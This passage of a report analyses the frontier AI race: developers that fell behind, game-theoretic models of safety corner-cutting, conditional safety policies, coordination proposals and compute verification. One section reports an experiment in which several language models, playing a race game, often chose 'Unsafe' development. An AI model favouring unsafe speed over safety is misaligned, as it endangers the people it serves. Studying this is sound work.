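Public institutions can afford a final training run of that size. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $9 million at the worked example's prices. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released four months later, used slightly less compute.

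Yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than the Swiss model. It uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so the same compute can train a much larger model, and Moonshot put more work into training it for coding and reasoning. The Swiss team also had other goals. It published its data and methods, respected websites' requests not to use their text, and covered more than a thousand languages. A public laboratory can get as much compute as was used to train a good model a year or two ago, but it may lack the engineers and repeated experiments needed to use that compute well.

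The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, takes a similar approach with its Olmo models. It publishes the training data, the code and intermediate versions of each model, so other researchers can study how abilities develop during training. Frontier developers rarely allow that. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million in cash and equipment for this work, enough to pay for six or seven days of OpenAI's research compute that year.

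Developers with even less money can start from someone else's open-weight model. R1 shows that the last stage can be cheap once a strong base model exists. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this approach to governments as well. They think only a few states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. Other countries can run models on their own hardware, negotiate guaranteed access to the best closed ones, keep open-weight models in reserve and share facilities with their neighbors. However, the best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so politics could cut off that supply too.

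### The cases side by side

The last column uses the three meanings of "fatal" from earlier: failing as a company, leaving the frontier and losing influence.

| Developer | Compute | Capital | Outcome | Was falling behind fatal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.6 million H100-equivalents at DeepMind, end of 2025 | Alphabet's profits | Recovered | No |
| Inflection | Planned 22,000 H100s in 2023 | $1.5 billion | Leaders went to Microsoft | It left the frontier, and nearly failed as a company |
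| Adept | Not public | $415 million | Leaders went to Amazon | Same |
| Character.AI | Not public | At least $150 million | Leaders went to Google | It stopped competing on models, but investors profited |
| xAI | 0.6 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | SpaceX's revenue and shareholders | Joined SpaceX, which rents out chips | It has left the frontier for now |
| Mistral | 18,000 chips announced in 2025 | About €4.7 billion in its last two rounds | Regional supplier that still trains large models | It is off the frontier, with some influence in Europe |
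| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | At least $1.2 billion more in Canada by 2030 | Up to $5 billion in the current round | Merging to serve businesses and governments | Both are off the frontier, and Aleph Alpha is losing its independence |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | From undisclosed amounts to a planned gigawatt | $2 billion to $3 billion each by the end of 2025 | Undecided | Too early to tell |
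| Moonshot | Limited by American rules | Private investors | Close follower | No, though slower releases could change that |

Money from outside the AI business explains much of why some developers that fell behind fared better than others. Google and xAI could draw on such money, and Mistral and Cohere have sponsors with their own reasons to keep them going. Inflection and Adept had only investors who expected a return from AI.

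Anthropic is an important exception. By mid-2023, Anthropic and Inflection had each raised about $1.5 billion at a valuation of around $4 billion, and neither had much revenue. Both turned to a cloud company for help. Anthropic stayed independent and took an investment from Amazon, which promised it $4 billion that September, while Inflection's leaders left for Microsoft six months later. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had the world's top-ranked model, which no one could have predicted from the two startups' 2023 budgets alone.

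Gaps in the record also make it hard to estimate how dangerous falling behind is. Companies often fail for several reasons, and a shortage of compute may be the one that sounds best to investors. Inflection lacked a profitable product, and Thinking Machines lost senior staff. Famous recoveries and expensive rescues also get more attention than small startups that give up. If 20 developers fell behind and the news covered only the four that recovered and the four that found a rich buyer, half of the reported cases would be recoveries, even though only one in five developers recovered.

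Most of these cases also come from years when investors were eager to fund AI. A startup that falls behind in a slump may find no company that wants to hire its staff, whereas in 2024 Microsoft, Amazon or Google could have been competing for them.

A list of developers that fell behind leaves out companies that never tried to lead, such as Apple. Apple has spent far less on AI than Google or Meta, and in January 2026 it agreed to base a new version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. That is less than SpaceX will charge Reflection AI for chips alone. Apple has to rely on a competitor for an important technology, but it can still sell its phones without having trained a frontier model.

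## Does the race weaken safety, and can rivals slow down together?

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to release models quickly, and safety work slows it down. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can hold up a launch, and safety research uses chips that could otherwise train a stronger model or serve customers. The developer bears most of the loss from a delay, even though the delay reduces a danger that everyone shares.

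Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $500 million in lost sales and lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three leading developers. If each developer is worth $300 billion, the testing is worth only $300 million to the developer paying for it, so that developer skips it. The testing is worth $900 million to the three developers together. If the disaster would also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, the testing is worth another $10 billion to the rest of the world.

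Lawsuits would not close this gap, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the reasons frontier developers may take too little care. Another is that safety research has high upfront costs, while rivals share many of its benefits.

### What happens when rivals share the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds,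 while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level s. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

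s = μ / (e × n)

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that skipping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

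In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Information about where the teams stand does too, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so none can respond to what a rival does.

Two models from 2026 allow such responses. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm earns more as it advances and less as its rival does. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

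If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race has a limit. In one example, firms stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per period if being ahead doesn't affect their market shares. If a lead does win market share, they continue until the rate is between about 0.43 and 0.8.

If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops. Faster news does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

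Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms slow down, pause and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive if both firms race:

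- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting slowdown.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last.
- Above (1 − g) × α, keeping pace can last, and a permanent race cannot.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by ignoring safety. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of α − β for each unit of speed. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full α, so it will do so only if the danger is greater. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, the danger threshold is 0.5 for slowing down together and 1 for slowing down alone. If safety research moves at nine tenths of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

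Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. A firm whose progress stays hidden for six months can race at twice the agreed speed and gain three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. Applying the paper's formula to one of its examples shows that, with a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint survives if progress stays hidden for no more than about 0.61 periods. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09 periods, so firms that are less afraid of disaster need to detect cheating much sooner.

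In these models, information adds to the danger when teams choose only once, but it can support restraint when each firm can threaten to speed up if the other does. The second case is more realistic because frontier developers release AI models repeatedly and watch one another closely.

### How much of the pressure comes from rivalry?

Gan tries to measure this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the capability scale described earlier, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, three equal developers each reserve 5 percent of their compute for safety and choose how much of the rest to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Half the industry's final value is a commercial prize, and a developer that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

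| Case | Compute used to advance capability | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Finishing early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximize their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

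The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize for speed accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction, if that change comes first, but only 39 percent if developers already count all the danger they create. The average of these two shares is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead of 75.

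Rivalry therefore causes roughly half the extra danger in this model, but the strength of that rivalry is an assumption. Gan set how much finishing early matters so that racing developers would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and took the 75 percent risk figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model leaves out the revenue developers earn along the way and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

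The results for a developer acting alone are useful even if the percentages are wrong. If one developer adopts the common rule's tiny research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. If every developer instead raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because racing becomes less dangerous and so they race harder.

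### People and language models play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, analyzing the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

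A winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved this risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would average 109 points in the 10 percent version and 12 in the 90 percent version.

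The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later, exploratory analyses, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's choice. For someone who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

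The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how much more often people would have chosen Safe without one. Choosing Unsafe endangered only the player who chose it, whereas a real disaster could harm everyone.

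In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The figure was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

These differences may not reflect attitudes to safety. Pham and colleagues tested whether a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Larger models may do better, but their choices are still weak evidence of how companies would behave.

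### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The companies' own documents are more direct evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commitments that depend on what other developers do.

| Date | Document | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | To "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection |
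| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Third version of Anthropic's policy | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops its earlier promise to pause on its own |

Anthropic's reason in 2024 was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" once someone else had created the danger. It said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Under its clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

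By 2026 Anthropic was arguing more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that condition, a company that is level with its rivals or unsure who is ahead has much less reason to wait.

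The clauses show that both companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that either has lowered one for that reason. The 2024 and 2025 versions apply only if a rival goes first, so they would do no harm if every developer kept its promises. The danger is that a company will misjudge what a rival has done, since outsiders can rarely inspect another company's safeguards.

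Some evidence suggests that safety work has already lost out to other priorities at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI far smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led that work with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

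In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's new models had only days, while a tester of GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. But automated testing doesn't address Leike's complaint, which was about compute.

### The case for staying at the frontier

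Anthropic replies that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than away from it, because there it can study the most capable models directly, fund safety research from its revenue and speak with more authority when governments write rules.

The argument about money is serious. If Anthropic spent 5 percent of its compute bill on safety in the third quarter of 2026, that was nearly $500 million, more than its entire compute bill for 2023. A small nonprofit could not spend anywhere near that much. But the 5 percent is Gan's assumption, and outsiders don't know the real share.

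A careful developer that joins the race also adds a competitor, which may make the others hurry. In Gan's model, two racing developers face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe and three face 75 percent. To bring the risk back to 53 percent, the third would have to make everyone's safety research between 1.5 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's presence may add less risk than this, because Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX would still be competing without it, and adding a fifth competitor probably raises the risk less than adding a third.

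Three kinds of evidence would support the argument:

- Safety research gets at least a steady share of compute as revenue grows, according to outside auditors.
- Rivals adopt safety methods that a developer could have found only with access to frontier models.
- The developer helps to pass rules that cost it something and that would probably have failed without its support.

There is a little evidence of the last kind. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill became law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Anthropic was already publishing such a framework, so the law required little change from the company, and the bill may have passed without its endorsement.

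### Attempts to slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

On July 28, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September the letter had 1,386 signatures. That month Amodei called for a slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

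On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord can lower risk by improving safety work but will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from finishing early.

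According to Mowshowitz's account of its October prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company on its own, but thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. That fits Gan's result that one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. It also fits Anthropic's financial interest, because its business plan depends on automating AI research.

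In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Critics say such rules would protect the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

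The objection is strongest against rules with a fixed cost. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt companies that train only small models, though a startup trying to reach the frontier would eventually lose the exemption.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how the law defines a "much stronger" model. If the comparison is with the best existing model, only the leader has to wait, and followers a few months behind could catch up. If the comparison is with the developer's own previous model, every developer has to wait, and their order stays the same.

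Developers could also profit from slowing down together. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each of two companies earned $50 billion more when both held back, before counting any benefit to safety. Customers would wait longer for better models. A regulator therefore has reason to suspect a pact among rivals, and Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement about research speed is easier to defend if the companies stay free to compete on price and to sell as much as they like.

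### What rivals would have to check

A company is unlikely to slow down for long unless it can tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Each proposal for a joint slowdown requires different information about rivals' compute.

| Proposal | What rivals would need to know about one another's compute |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | How much compute AI systems use for AI research, including in other countries |
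| Amodei's waiting period | When a stronger model became usable, and whether any chips are running it for research during the wait |
| Government power to block training | The size and timing of large runs, including runs split between sites |
| White House accord | Nothing about the amount or use of compute, only whether auditors have checked each company's controls |
| Gan's common rule | How each company divides all its compute between capability research, safety and customers |
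| One developer acting alone | Nothing, although it would want to know whether others had followed |

Large training runs are the easiest to monitor. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reviews research finding that outsiders can detect and count large amounts of compute, and that monitoring chips can verify limits on large runs. Cloud companies can also see whether a customer is training a model or running one. This distinction is less useful than it used to be, because reinforcement learning and automated research both involve a lot of inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder still, since the same experiment can serve both.

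An agreement enforced by counting chips could limit the largest training runs fairly reliably, but not the smaller experiments that lead to better methods. If inspectors had measured OpenAI's compute to within 5 percent at the end of 2025, about 85,000 H100-equivalents would have been left unaccounted for. That much compute could complete the training run in this report's first example in about 12 days. A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take more than ten months, giving inspectors many chances to notice.

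Google, Amazon and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic, so these rivals already know how much capacity they supply. Anthropic is unlikely to want them to see what it does with those chips, which is a reason to have an independent inspector check instead.

The inspector would also have to work quickly. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a single assessment. If an agreement held developers to half speed and one of them ran at full speed for 11 weeks before anyone noticed, it would gain five and a half weeks of full-speed progress over the others. Evaluators who stayed inside each company could notice much sooner, and hosting them is the one part of the plan that Anthropic has said it will accept without waiting for its rivals.
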